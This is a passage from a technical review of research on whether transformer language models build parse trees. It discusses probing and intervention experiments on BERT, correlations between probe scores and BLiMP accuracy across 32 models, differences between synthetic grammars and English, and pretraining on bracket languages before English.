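Dropout probes had larger effects on ordinary BERT than standard probes did, and depth probes now worked too. The method also changed a question-answering BERT's answers in the direction each parse predicts. The effects were clearest for sentences with two nouns joined by "and", and smaller for relative clauses and phrases like "with the telescope". Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so the probe that recovers trees most accurately isn't necessarily the best for finding out what a model uses.

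Dropout probes still found no effect in two versions of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The probabilities never moved by more than one percentage point. But in every test, both models answered that the second sentence followed from the first, whichever parse the researchers gave them. A model strongly biased toward one answer may need a much larger intervention to show an effect.

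Tucker and colleagues also tried to improve the question-answering model by moving its hidden states towards the correct parse. One test used the sentence "the person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green" and asked what was green. The plural verb "were" shows that the keys were green. The model's answers improved, which suggests that the intervention did more than damage the model. However, the researchers supplied the correct parse, so the improvement shows only that the later layers can respond to a parse. It doesn't show that the model would normally work out the parse and use it.

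### Are the altered hidden states realistic?

Any of these interventions could produce hidden states that no real sentence would, and later layers' responses to them might reveal little about normal processing. The risk is greatest with the original erasure method, since it sometimes removed almost every direction in the space. AlterRep makes the clause signal four times as strong, although Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other strengths. In the parse experiments, the optimisation stops when the probe's error is low enough or no longer improves, even if the result doesn't resemble a normal hidden state.

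Tucker and colleagues saw possible signs of this problem. When they pushed the question-answering model furthest towards the correct parse with the probes that used the most dropout, its performance got worse again. They suspect that the hidden states had moved outside their normal range.

A related concern is that gradient-based changes resemble adversarial attacks, where tiny changes to an image make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the 2021 paper, Tucker and colleagues reply that they choose between two valid parses of an ambiguous sentence, so neither target is an error. The changes could still reach a valid parse in an unnatural way. The better defence is that each parse shifted the predictions towards the words that fit it, since general damage would not be expected to favour "were" with one parse and "was" with the other.

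Activation patching, which many of the agreement studies use, reduces the risk by copying activations from another real sentence. The model actually produces each copied value, though the combination may still be unusual. The copied activations may also contain information about the other sentence besides its structure.

Grammar-trained models offer a better check, because the grammar determines what the output should be after an intervention. Consider a small grammar with the following rules:

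```
S → A X  0.5        S → B Y  0.5
A → 1 2  1.0        B → 2 1  1.0
X → 3    0.9        X → 4    0.1
Y → 3    0.2        Y → 4    0.8
```

After "1 2", a well-trained model gives token 3 a probability of 90%. An experimenter could replace the model's record of A with a record of B. If the model's prediction depends on that record alone, the probability of 3 should fall to exactly 20%. If it stays at 90%, the model either doesn't use the record or has another copy of it. If the model starts to predict 1 or 2, which can never come next, the intervention has probably damaged something else. In English, nobody knows exactly how much more likely "were" should become after an intervention.

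### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, examined whether models do better on tests of grammar when probes can recover their trees more accurately, as one might expect if models rely on those trees. They compared 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, RoBERTa and T5. Of these, 21 process text from left to right.

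They trained three probes for each model, using Penn Treebank sentences with automatically produced dependency trees. The first was the structural probe. The second was a variant that rotates and rescales the hidden states instead of applying an unrestricted linear map. The third predicts each word's head, so it also has to get the direction of each link right.

They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. The probe compared only words with the same part of speech, so that it would measure the general quality of the hidden states rather than syntax.

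The researchers then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, and fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

```
BLiMP accuracy = b₀ + b₁ · probe score + error
```

For the structural probe, the slope b₁ was 0.133, so a model whose UUAS was 10 points higher would be expected to score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The adjusted R² was 0.049, so probe scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models. The rotated variant gave similar results, and the slope for the head probe was zero.

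BLiMP covers 13 areas of grammar, and results for most of them were no better. For subject-verb agreement, the slope for the structural probe was slightly negative. The syntactic probes showed only one significant relationship, for agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. The control probe, which was not designed to measure syntax, also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading much into a single significant result.

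They also looked at individual sentences where one link should matter most. In "the prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate", and a model that makes this link should prefer the plural verb. They ran two tests on agreement and two on sentences like "she knows what the guard found", where the critical link joins "what" to "found". For each sentence, they checked whether the probe found the link and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. In three of the four tests, these outcomes matched (both succeeded or both failed) only 40% to 60% of the time in most models.

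These match rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a probe finds the link in 50 of 100 sentences and the model prefers the correct version in 90. If the outcomes are unrelated, they will match in about 50 sentences. If the model is always right when the probe finds the link, and all 10 of its errors are among the other 50 sentences, they will match in 60. The reported range is therefore compatible with no relationship or quite a strong one.

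Agarwal and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. For each model and each of BLiMP's 67 tests, they compared the average probe score on sentences the model judged correctly with the average on sentences it judged incorrectly. Only eight tests had at least five models, out of 32, with significantly higher probe scores on the sentences they judged correctly. So even within a single model, the probe's trees usually aren't more accurate for the sentences the model judges correctly.

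A given model could still use its trees despite these results. Suppose two models both use a tree to find the subject, and both get 90% of minimal pairs right. If only one stores the tree in a form that suits a linear probe, their probe scores could be 85% and 70%. The probe scores would then not predict accuracy, even though both models depend on a tree. Probe scores could also predict accuracy when models don't use the trees, because larger models might do better on both probes and grammar tests without using the trees for grammar.

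The sample is also fairly small, and its 32 models aren't fully independent because they include several sizes from the same families. The reported slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, BLiMP scores would rise three points for every 10 points of UUAS, which would be a meaningful relationship.

Agarwal and colleagues made no causal interventions, and they say their mostly negative results left no correlation whose cause they could investigate. But interventions are still worthwhile when the correlation across models is weak, because they can show whether a single model uses the structure that probes find. For example, probes could read clause boundaries in every layer of BERT, but the boundaries affected its predictions only in the middle layers. The weak correlation is a good reason not to use a probe score as a substitute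 for testing a model's grammar.

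## How do synthetic grammars differ from natural language?

Parsing is more useful for predicting strings from synthetic grammars such as cfg3 than for predicting English, and a model has fewer alternatives to it. A cfg3 string has no punctuation, function words or word meanings to show where phrases begin and end. English has all of these, as well as features that cfg3 lacks, such as phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind. A transformer could therefore learn different mechanisms from the two kinds of data, even if a probe found a tree in both cases.

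Allen-Zhu and Li chose the layered design of cfg3 because it gives clean results. They do not claim that their findings cover all context-free grammars, and they did not study how GPT parses English sentences. They did train models on a grammar taken from English, which was far easier to learn than cfg3.

### How much parsing does English require?

The English grammar came from the Penn Treebank. Its tokens are part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun", instead of words. To speed up testing, Allen-Zhu and Li dropped every rule that occurs fewer than 50 times in the treebank, which left 44 symbols and 156 rules.

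| | cfg3f | Penn Treebank grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens | 3 | 30 |
| Nonterminals | 16 | 14 |
| Most rules for one nonterminal | 4 | 65 |
| Typical string length | 247 tokens | 28 tokens |
| Entropy of a whole string | 268 bits | about 60 bits |

With 30 tokens, neighbouring tags often reveal the phrase they belong to. An adverb followed by an adjective, as in "very old", must be part of an adjective phrase. In the printed cfg3 grammar, by contrast, four of the nine possible token pairs ("1 1", "1 2", "3 2" and "3 3") can form a complete constituent. Each also occurs inside a three-token rule, so the pair alone doesn't show which case applies.

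A model with two layers, four heads per layer and 135,000 parameters generated valid strings from the treebank grammar about 95% of the time. A model with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. Models this small could not learn cfg3f, which is close to the limit of what the 86-million-parameter GPT-2 small can learn.

A two-layer model that merged constituents one level per layer would build only two levels, and most English trees have more. The smallest model therefore probably relied heavily on local patterns of tags, although Allen-Zhu and Li do not report probing it.

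This is weak evidence about English, because the grammar is very permissive. It has 65 ways to expand a noun phrase, and the treebank's label for noun phrases doesn't record number, so the grammar accepts "the keys to the cabinet is". English does require long-range structure in places, such as at a verb that follows a relative clause. It also has local ambiguity. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "the complex houses", where "houses" is the verb even though the three words look like a noun phrase.

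Parsing helps predict some words in an English sentence, but much of the sentence is predictable from nearby words. Strings in cfg3f are ambiguous throughout. This difference pushes a cfg3 model towards a complete parse, and an English model towards local patterns plus specialised mechanisms for common long-range relations. The small agreement circuits in Pythia and the good recovery of short phrases from attention would both fit this mixture.

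### A fixed number of levels

Every cfg3 rule leads one level down, as in this path through the printed rules:

```
root → 20 20
20   → 16 17
16   → 15 15
15   → 10 10
10   → 8 9 9
8    → 1 2
```

The numbers get smaller at every step, so a 16 can never contain another 16. After six steps only tokens remain, which makes the language finite, though enormous.

English grammar is recursive. In the toy grammar, the rules NP → NP PP and PP → P NP together let noun phrases nest inside other noun phrases to any depth, as in "the key to the door of the house".

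Each symbol in cfg3 always appears at the same height in the tree, so a 12-layer transformer can handle the grammar by giving each level its own layers. English is recursive, so noun phrases appear at many depths, and the same approach would require learning their rules separately for each depth. Recursion should therefore favour a single merging operation that the model can apply at any depth. Experiments on cfg3 can't show whether a transformer has learned such an operation, because cfg3 has no recursion.

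Training may put little pressure on a model to handle deep nesting, because deep nesting is rare. With the toy grammar's probabilities, fewer than 1% of noun phrases contain prepositional phrases nested five deep, so a model that handled only four levels would make few errors. Schulz and colleagues make a similar point about their small transformers, which failed after deeply nested prefixes. Such prefixes rarely occur in strings sampled from the grammar, so the failures add little to the average error that training reduces.

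### One tree or several

A probe must be trained on correct answers, so Allen-Zhu and Li probed only grammars whose strings nearly always have a single tree. They also built two families, cfg8 and cfg0, in which a nonterminal can rewrite as a single symbol. Many of their strings have several valid trees, which leaves most tokens without a unique ancestor to predict. Although this ambiguity made the trees hard to probe, GPT-2 small still learned both families almost perfectly, especially in the versions with newer position encodings.

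In the less balanced grammars that were probed, called cfg9, only one nonterminal per level could rewrite as a single symbol. A candidate grammar was discarded if any of a few strings sampled from it had more than one parse tree.

This selection leaves out a common feature of English, which is that a sentence's structure can depend on what its words mean. "The guard opened the door with a key" and "the guard opened the door with a window" have the same sequence of tags, but "with a key" modifies "opened" and "with a window" modifies "door". Readers can tell the difference because they know what keys and windows are for.

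A cfg3 model has to track several partial analyses, but the rest of the string eventually rules out all but one. In a globally ambiguous language, the best predictor can average the predictions of all the analyses, weighted by their probabilities, without settling on one. The two trees for "the key opens the door to the cabinets" have probabilities of 60% and 40% under the toy grammar, and an ideal model of that grammar would preserve those probabilities. A probe trained to output a single tree would score such a model as wrong much of the time. A fairer probe would predict the probabilities, which a dynamic-programming parser can compute for any synthetic grammar.

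Experiments by Parley and colleagues suggest that networks can learn despite this kind of ambiguity. They trained convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens in small windows, to identify the symbol at the top of each string's tree. Even when many strings were compatible with several symbols, the networks' error fell to the lowest level that the ambiguity allows. However, these grammars had only two levels.

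Natural text also contains mistakes. When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced some of the tokens in a prefix, models trained on clean strings produced a correct ending only about 30% of the time. Adding errors to a tenth of the training data raised this to 60–82%, depending on the kind of error, as long as the models favoured their most probable tokens. Noisy text pushes a model towards weighing the evidence for an analysis rather than discarding it after one impossible token, which is enough to rule it out in a clean grammar.

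### Words as labels and words with meanings

Allen-Zhu and Li made their grammars slightly more like English with what they call implicit grammars. They took cfg3i, one of the cfg3 family, and replaced each of its three tokens with a bag of words, much as "noun" stands for many nouns. To produce a string, the program generates a sequence of cfg3i tokens and then draws a random word from each token's bag. They tried eight versions, which differed in the total number of words (90 or 300), whether the bags overlapped, and whether the words were equally frequent.

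In six of the eight versions, GPT_rel generated valid strings at least 98.9% of the time. It also in effect learned the parts of speech, since words from the same bag ended up with similar embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before its first layer.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that bags of words don't make a grammar harder to learn, but their results include an exception. When the bags overlapped and there were only 90 words, the original GPT's accuracy was 70% to 75% and GPT_rel's was 92% to 98%. Such overlap is common in English. For example, "open" can be a verb or an adjective.

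A larger difference is that the program draws each word from its bag independently of the other words. If "key" and "door" are in the noun bag and have equal frequencies, "the door opens the key" is as likely as "the key opens the door". A word therefore carries no information about the rest of the string beyond which bag it came from.

English words constrain one another, which could have two opposing effects on a model. The model could use meaning to guess the structure without parsing, and the fall in probe scores on nonsense words suggests that such cues matter. But the constraints often hold between the main words of phrases, which could lead the model to track dependencies. "Opens" helps to predict "door", even in "opens the heavy old wooden door", so linking the two words directly improves prediction. In an implicit grammar, such a link doesn't help. English should therefore favour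 attention heads that follow dependencies, while in cfg3 the ends of constituents are the natural places to store and retrieve information.

### Links that cross

Some languages have patterns that no context-free grammar can generate. The best-known argument for this is Stuart Shieber's, from 1985, based on Swiss German. In a subordinate clause, the words of "we let the children help Hans paint the house" can come in the order "we the children Hans the house let help paint". The noun phrases after "we" come in the same order as the verbs they go with, so lines connecting each noun phrase to its verb cross.

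Each verb determines the case of its noun phrase, so case marking reflects which noun phrase goes with which verb. "Help" requires the dative, while "let" and "paint" require the accusative. Shieber argued that speakers can extend the pattern without limit. A context-free grammar can match any number of pairs when they are nested, with the last noun phrase going with the first verb, but not when they cross, as they do here.

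Merging neighbouring constituents would not bring "Hans" and "help" together, because other words separate them. Crossing links would push a transformer towards linking matching words directly through attention, which can span any distance. The effect on a model trained mainly on English is probably small. Schulz and colleagues describe the vast majority of natural-language syntax as context-free.

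### Masked words and next words

Much of the evidence from natural language comes from BERT and related models. DeBERTa, trained the same way on cfg3f, encoded the levels near the root poorly, so one might expect BERT to have the same weakness in English.

Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation for this result is that the 20 or so tokens around the gap are usually enough to fill it, which gives some reason to doubt that the result holds for English. Twenty tokens are about 8% of a typical cfg3f string, but they are most of a 28-token English sentence and often include the main subject and verb. A model that used only those tokens could still get information about the top of the parse tree.

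The objective may have more effect on where the model stores the tree, because only left-to-right prediction favours storing it at the ends of constituents. BERT and GPT_rel differ in both training data and objective, so a difference between their attention heads could come from either.

### How a hierarchy can emerge from correlations

Neither kind of model receives trees in training, so the strings must contain clues to the hidden symbols. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, showed how correlations between tokens can provide these clues.

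Suppose a hidden symbol X produces "1 2" or "3 1", and another, Y, produces "2 2" or "1 3". The next token is 1 in 90% of cases after X and 20% after Y. Someone who saw only the strings would find that 1 follows "1 2" and "3 1" equally often, and follows "2 2" and "1 3" less often. They could label the two groups, and the labels would correspond to X and Y. Replacing each pair with its label produces a shorter string, in which the same procedure can find the next level of hidden symbols.

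Higher levels need more data because correlations weaken with distance in the tree, and a weak correlation is hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample. Cagnetta and Wyart calculated how many training strings are needed to detect level ℓ, counting up from the tokens:

```
P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))
```

Each level of the grammar has v symbols, each symbol has m rules, and each rule produces s symbols. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, a model needs about 340 strings to learn the first level, 22,000 to learn the second and 1.4 million to learn the third. A model that learned the frequency of every eight-token string separately would have to see about 67 million different strings.

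Transformers trained on such data improved in steps, at roughly the predicted training set sizes. Cagnetta and Wyart also tested what convolutional networks represent by replacing part of a string with other tokens that the same hidden symbol could have produced. Once the training set reached the predicted size, this replacement hardly changed the relevant internal representations, but changing the hidden symbol still did. The networks had therefore learned to represent the symbol regardless of which tokens it produced.

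The calculation assumes that every tree has the same shape, that all the rules for a symbol are equally likely, and that no sequence of symbols can come from two different parents. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that real text satisfies none of these conditions. Because the shape is fixed, the learner already has the phrase boundaries and only needs to find the labels. The rules must also produce some combinations of symbols more often than others, because otherwise all strings are equally likely and there are no correlations to learn from.

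Parley and colleagues removed the fixed shape by letting each symbol produce either two or three others, as in cfg3. Two neighbouring tokens may form a constituent, belong to a larger one or lie on either side of a boundary. Their algorithm measures how strongly each pair of tokens correlates with the symbol at the top of the tree. They prove that, with a large enough vocabulary, the pairs that form constituents stand out. The algorithm groups these pairs by their correlations, subtracts their influence from the correlations of three-token sequences, and finds the three-part rules in what remains. It uses the rules to locate possible constituents and repeats the process one level up.

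The theory also predicts how much data a neural network needs. In one set of grammars, doubling the number of symbols per level should quadruple the amount of data needed. Results for convolutional networks and transformers on trees of two and three levels were consistent with this prediction.

The networks received the top symbol of every training string as a label, which no language model gets. Parley and colleagues expect the token being predicted to serve as the label in ordinary language modelling, but they leave the calculation for future work. Their grammars also have random rules and no recursion.

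Cagnetta and Wyart tested part of their theory on real text, using Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles split into single characters. If distant correlations are harder to detect, a model with little data should gain nothing from a long context. The measured correlations implied that doubling the useful context takes about seven times as much data, and the transformers' learning curves matched this prediction. This supports the link between the amount of data and the length of useful context, but it doesn't show that the models found phrases, because characters and words also correlate for reasons other than syntax. "Doctor" and "hospital" often occur near each other without forming a constituent, so a model that groups words by their correlations could build a hierarchy of topics as well as one of phrases.

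In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested how well a tree-shaped computation predicts real text. Their "tree-gram" merges the vectors of neighbouring tokens, repeatedly merges the results up a shallow tree, then passes information back down to predict the next token. They trained it mainly on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. Given up to about eight tokens of context, it predicted as well as the best language models in the comparison. With longer contexts of up to 32 tokens, deep transformers of the same size did better, though Das and colleagues caution that their training method may partly explain the gap.

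The basic tree-gram merges the same positions in every sentence, regardless of where its phrases begin and end. When Das and colleagues made many tree shapes available to the model, it used mainly a few, and removing up to 95% of the shapes at each level hardly affected its predictions. Over short distances, then, a model can benefit from combining neighbouring words hierarchically without computing each sentence's parse tree.

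## What do experiments on both kinds of data show?

A probe can recover rough parse trees for real English sentences from a transformer trained only on text from an English-like grammar. Training on a formal language first can also help a model learn English from less text, and some attention heads from that initial training stay important for English. These experiments show that synthetic and natural text share some information and that a model can use some of the same components for both, but they don't show that grammar-trained and pretrained language models parse by the same mechanism.

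### The probabilities behind a masked word

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, trained versions of RoBERTa on text from a PCFG for English to find out whether they learn something like the inside-outside algorithm, which Parley also looked for. The algorithm's inside probability is the chance that a nonterminal produces a given span of neighbouring words, and its outside probability is the chance of producing the rest of the sentence with that nonterminal in the span's place.

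The product of the inside and outside probabilities is the total probability of all derivations in which the nonterminal covers that span. Dividing this product by the probability of the sentence gives the marginal span probability, which is how likely the span is to be a constituent of that type in this sentence.

In the toy grammar, "the key opens the door to the cabinets" has two trees, and "the door to the cabinets" is a noun phrase in only one of them. Each short noun phrase, such as "the key", has a probability of 0.7 × 1/3, or 0.233. The calculation for the longer noun phrase is:

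```
inside    = 0.3 × 0.233 × 0.233  = 0.0163   (NP → NP PP)
outside   = 0.233 × 0.8          = 0.187    ("the key", VP → V NP)
product   = 0.0163 × 0.187       = 0.00305
sentence  = 0.00305 + 0.00203    = 0.00508  (both trees)
marginal  = 0.00305 / 0.00508    = 0.60
```

The competing verb phrase, "opens the door", has a marginal probability of 0.40. A parser can choose a single tree by finding the one whose constituents' marginal probabilities have the highest sum.

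These quantities also give the best possible prediction of a masked word. The outside probability for a single position depends only on the other words, so it is available even when the word itself is hidden:

```
P(word | rest) = Σ_A P(A → word) · outside(A) / Σ_B outside(B)
```

Suppose the rest of the sentence implies a 75% chance that the missing word is a noun and a 25% chance that it is an adjective, and that "old" accounts for 2% of nouns and 10% of adjectives. The best estimate of the probability that the missing word is "old" is then 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 4%. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) derived an equivalent formula at about the same time in *Transparency at the Source*.

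Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the lowest possible error on text from a PCFG. A model could compute the same probabilities another way, so good predictions alone don't show that it runs this algorithm.

### Reading English trees from a grammar-trained model

The grammar came from the Penn Treebank's annotated trees. It generates sentences that follow English phrase patterns, but whether the words make sense together plays no part in how they are chosen. A model trained on such text can't learn to use meaning as a guide to syntax.

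Zhao and colleagues probed the hidden states for constituency trees, using depth labels like those of Vilares and colleagues. The probe's input was each word's hidden state and that of the end-of-sentence token. The table gives unlabelled F1, averaged over sentences, for the model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. The last column gives the exact inside-outside algorithm's score on the same test sentences.

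| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Linear probe | Two-layer probe | Exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG text | PCFG text | 71.3 | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank | 69.3 | 71.3 | 78.8 |
| PCFG text | Penn Treebank | 64.3 | 67.0 | 78.8 |

At layer 0, before any attention, every score was below 41%.

All three rows describe the same grammar-trained transformer. Only some of the sentences given to it and to the probe were natural. The last row is the most informative, because neither the transformer nor the probe was trained on natural sentences. The syntax the model learned from synthetic text was enough to recover much of the structure of real English. This is evidence of shared information, but it doesn't show how a model pretrained on English represents that information.

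Part of the large gain over layer 0 could come from access to neighbouring words, because the layer-0 baseline gives the probe only one word and the end marker. In a further test, the two-layer probe received three adjacent words from layer 0 and scored 62.7%, 63.9% and 57.0% in the three settings, only 7 to 11 points below the best layer. As Zhao and colleagues point out, F1 gives every constituent equal weight and most constituents are short, so a probe can score well without finding the large ones.

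They therefore also trained probes to predict the marginal probabilities of spans of a given length. The probe read the final-layer hidden states of a span's first and last words. As a control, they gave each pair of words a fixed random number to predict instead. The table gives correlations with the targets on Penn Treebank sentences:

| Words in span | Linear probe | Linear, random targets | Two-layer probe | Two-layer, random targets |
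|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For short spans, the probes predict the real probabilities much better than they predict the random numbers. For ten-word spans, the linear probe does worse on the real task than on the control, and the two-layer probe's advantage on the real task shrinks to 0.09. So the evidence is weakest for large constituents, where parsing would differ most from recognising local patterns.

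To show that a transformer can run the algorithm, Zhao and colleagues constructed one that computes longer spans layer by layer. The exact version needs about 1,600 attention heads per layer for the English grammar. They reduced this to 15 by ignoring rare nonterminals and compressing the rest, which lowered F1 from 78.8% to 71.3%. The smaller version still needs 51 layers for a 25-word sentence.

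The trained models had at most 12 layers, and probe scores nearly stopped rising after the third or fourth layer. Their heads also attended over many different distances within one layer, whereas each layer of the constructed transformer handles a single span length. The trained models therefore don't follow the construction step by step. They may approximate the algorithm in some other way, or use a quite different method that produces correlated quantities. The paper doesn't establish which.

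### Checking a model against its source

Besides probing what a model contains, researchers can use a known grammar to calculate how good the model's predictions could be. Jumelet and Zuidema built a much larger grammar for this purpose, using 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. Their method splits broad categories such as "noun phrase" into narrower ones whenever that makes the original text more probable. The grammar has about 2.5 million rules, most of which produce single words.

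They trained small transformers on 97 million tokens from this grammar. The table shows perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Masked models can use words on both sides of the gap, so they have fewer plausible choices.

| Model | Best possible on grammar text | Trained model on grammar text | Same architecture on original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, masked words | 63.9 | 71.1 | 41.1 |
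| GPT-2, next words | 183.1 | 192.8 | 115.0 |

GPT-2 came within about 5% of the best possible perplexity and DeBERTa within about 11%. The best possible value is less certain for GPT-2 because a slow algorithm restricted the test to 1,100 tokens. The masked models learned faster but levelled off after about 500,000 sentences, while the left-to-right models kept improving with more data.

On the original text, both architectures did better than any model could on the grammar's text. Real sentences contain useful clues that the grammar loses, even with 2.5 million rules. Some of these clues are probably links between particular words, like the one between "opens" and "door" discussed earlier.

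The probing results also differ from those on pretrained models. A probe for parts of speech reached about 90% accuracy on the grammar-trained DeBERTa, tested on words that were not in the probe's training data. Part-of-speech information was available from about the third layer and did not fade near the top. Earlier work on BERT, by contrast, found that the upper layers are less informative about parts of speech and seem to encode the meaning of the sentence. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a model trained on their grammar's text has to rely more on syntax throughout. If so, the layer where syntax is easiest to read depends partly on what else a model has to learn from its training text.

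They also found that the further the model's probability for a word was from the true one, the less probability the probe tended to give to the correct part of speech, with a correlation of −0.51. They conclude that a model must represent parts of speech to predict well.

The correlation doesn't establish that, because the probe also did better on words that the grammar itself made more probable (a correlation of 0.54), so difficult words could cause both kinds of error. Since the grammar is known, one could test this by comparing only words with the same true probability. The probe also tested for word classes, not trees, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on larger constituents.

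### Brackets before English

Another way to combine the two kinds of data is to train one model on both in turn. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020) trained LSTMs first on music or Java code and then on natural language. Starting with either one improved the results on natural language, although neither shares any vocabulary with it. Starting with either of two artificial languages also helped, by equal amounts.

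Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, ran a similar experiment with transformers. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a formal language for a short time, then on about 665 million tokens of English web text. Three of their languages consist of brackets:

- In 1-Dyck, there is one type of bracket, and every bracket that opens must close.
- In k-Dyck, there are several types, and the brackets must nest properly, as in `([])`.
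- In k-Shuffle Dyck, brackets of different types may also cross, as in `([)]`.

The fourth language, called ww, repeats a random sequence, as in "123123". The main experiments used 64 types of bracket. The next table gives the results after English training, with the model trained on each formal language for the length of time that worked best. Lower loss is better. The last column shows how well the model predicts a list of words it has already seen in the same passage.

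| First stage | Context-free? | Loss on English | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| 1-Dyck | yes | 3.760 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| k-Dyck | yes | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | no | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| ww | no | 3.792 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Random integers | – | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |
| More English | – | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |

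Training on any of the three bracket languages lowered the loss on English, and the two with many bracket types lowered it more than an extra stage of English did. But too much bracket training did harm. Training on random integers also made the loss worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Text that imitated k-Shuffle Dyck's short sequences without following its rules helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, so the benefit doesn't come only from which brackets tend to occur next to each other.

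Hu and colleagues then trained Pythia-1b on 1.63 billion tokens of English. When they first trained it on about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, it reached the same final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. However, models of this size usually train on far more text, and the benefit might shrink with longer training. The evidence for better grammar in the smaller model is also weak, because its BLiMP score rose by less than one percentage point and the margin of error on the baseline was 1.1 points.

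### Was the best language context-free?

The most useful language, k-Shuffle Dyck, is not context-free. Its crossing brackets resemble the Swiss German pattern described earlier. Hu and colleagues discuss Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's 2023 follow-up to their music experiments, in which non-context-free languages also transferred best.

But k-Dyck, which is context-free, was only 0.002 behind k-Shuffle Dyck on English loss, well within the margin of error of about 0.015, and was marginally ahead on BLiMP. k-Shuffle Dyck's clearer advantages were that it needed half as much first-stage training and did better on repeated lists. Crossing brackets may make the first stage more efficient, but these results give little reason to think that they teach more English grammar.

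Hu and colleagues propose that a useful first language should have hierarchical dependencies and belong to a class that transformers can learn to handle at any length. They define this class with C-RASP, a restricted programming language based on counting. The results fit this only partly. Both 1-Dyck and k-Dyck are hierarchical, but 1-Dyck is in the class and k-Dyck is not, and k-Dyck worked better. (The comparison isn't clean, because 1-Dyck has only two tokens and k-Dyck has 128.)

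The success of k-Shuffle Dyck also casts doubt on the idea that the first stage teaches parsing. A string with crossing brackets has no single tree. The program that generates these strings chooses at random among the types still open when it closes a bracket. A model can therefore predict the strings by counting the open brackets of each type, without working out which bracket opened last. Predicting k-Dyck does require knowing which opened last, much as parsing a sentence requires knowing which clause is still unfinished.

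### What carries over to English?

Hu and colleagues tested whether the model reuses what it learned from brackets. After the k-Shuffle Dyck stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on English. Finally, they left the selected heads intact and replaced the output of each other head with its average.

The selected half of the heads predicted English better and scored higher on BLiMP than either the other half or randomly chosen halves. The difference was far too large to be due to chance. Keeping only the selected heads hurt accuracy on word forms more than on syntax and meaning. The full model did best, so the other heads contribute too.

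This is good evidence that some components are reusable, but a head can stay important while its function changes. The heads continued to learn during English training, and the test doesn't show whether a head that once tracked brackets now tracks subjects, clause boundaries or something unrelated to syntax. It also doesn't show whether any of the heads are boundary-linking heads. A useful control would select heads after a first stage of training on random strings. If those heads also stayed important, early training of any kind might explain the result.

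Part of the benefit may come from a general ability to look things up. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a list of 30 keys and values and asked for the value paired with one key. Accuracy was about 10% without a first training stage and 98% after a first stage on Dyck brackets. A model could use the same ability to find the word that a verb depends on, but it could also use it to repeat a name from an earlier paragraph.

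Jiang and colleagues' experiments with larger text collections show that the first stage of training doesn't need nested structure to be useful. They used simple operations on lists, such as sorting or removing duplicates. After training on only 2.1 million tokens of this data, a model reached the usual loss on English web text with 55% of the usual data. They found continued benefits in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The data saving is larger than the one for k-Shuffle Dyck, although the models and amounts of text differed. Faster learning of English is therefore weak evidence that a model has transferred any syntax.

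Researchers also disagree about which layers hold the useful weights. Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention layers or the feedforward layers from the first stage, reset the other kind to random values, and then trained on English. Keeping the feedforward layers worked better, and training then took 42% of the usual amount of English text. For computer code without comments, keeping the attention layers worked better.

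*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports the opposite for natural text. Its models first train on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to local rules. On web text, most of the benefit came from the attention weights, and keeping the feedforward weights made results worse. The trained models also had 22 times as many heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token as models with random weights. Such heads help with any text with repetition, whether or not it has a grammar.

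The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models learned different things in the first stage of training. The cellular automata study suggests that feedforward layers store patterns specific to their training data, so these layers help only when those patterns suit the later text. Neither result rules out that models reuse heads after bracket training, since the relevant experiments in *Procedural Pretraining* used lists instead of brackets.

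*Logic Before Language* (2026) applies the same method to formal logic. It replaces the model's input and output weights for logical symbols before English training begins, so anything the model carries over has to be in the layers between them. A sensible next step for bracket-trained models would be to search for one specific kind of head, as the cellular automata study did. If researchers first identified heads that match nested brackets, they could follow those heads through English training and check whether they come to link constituents.

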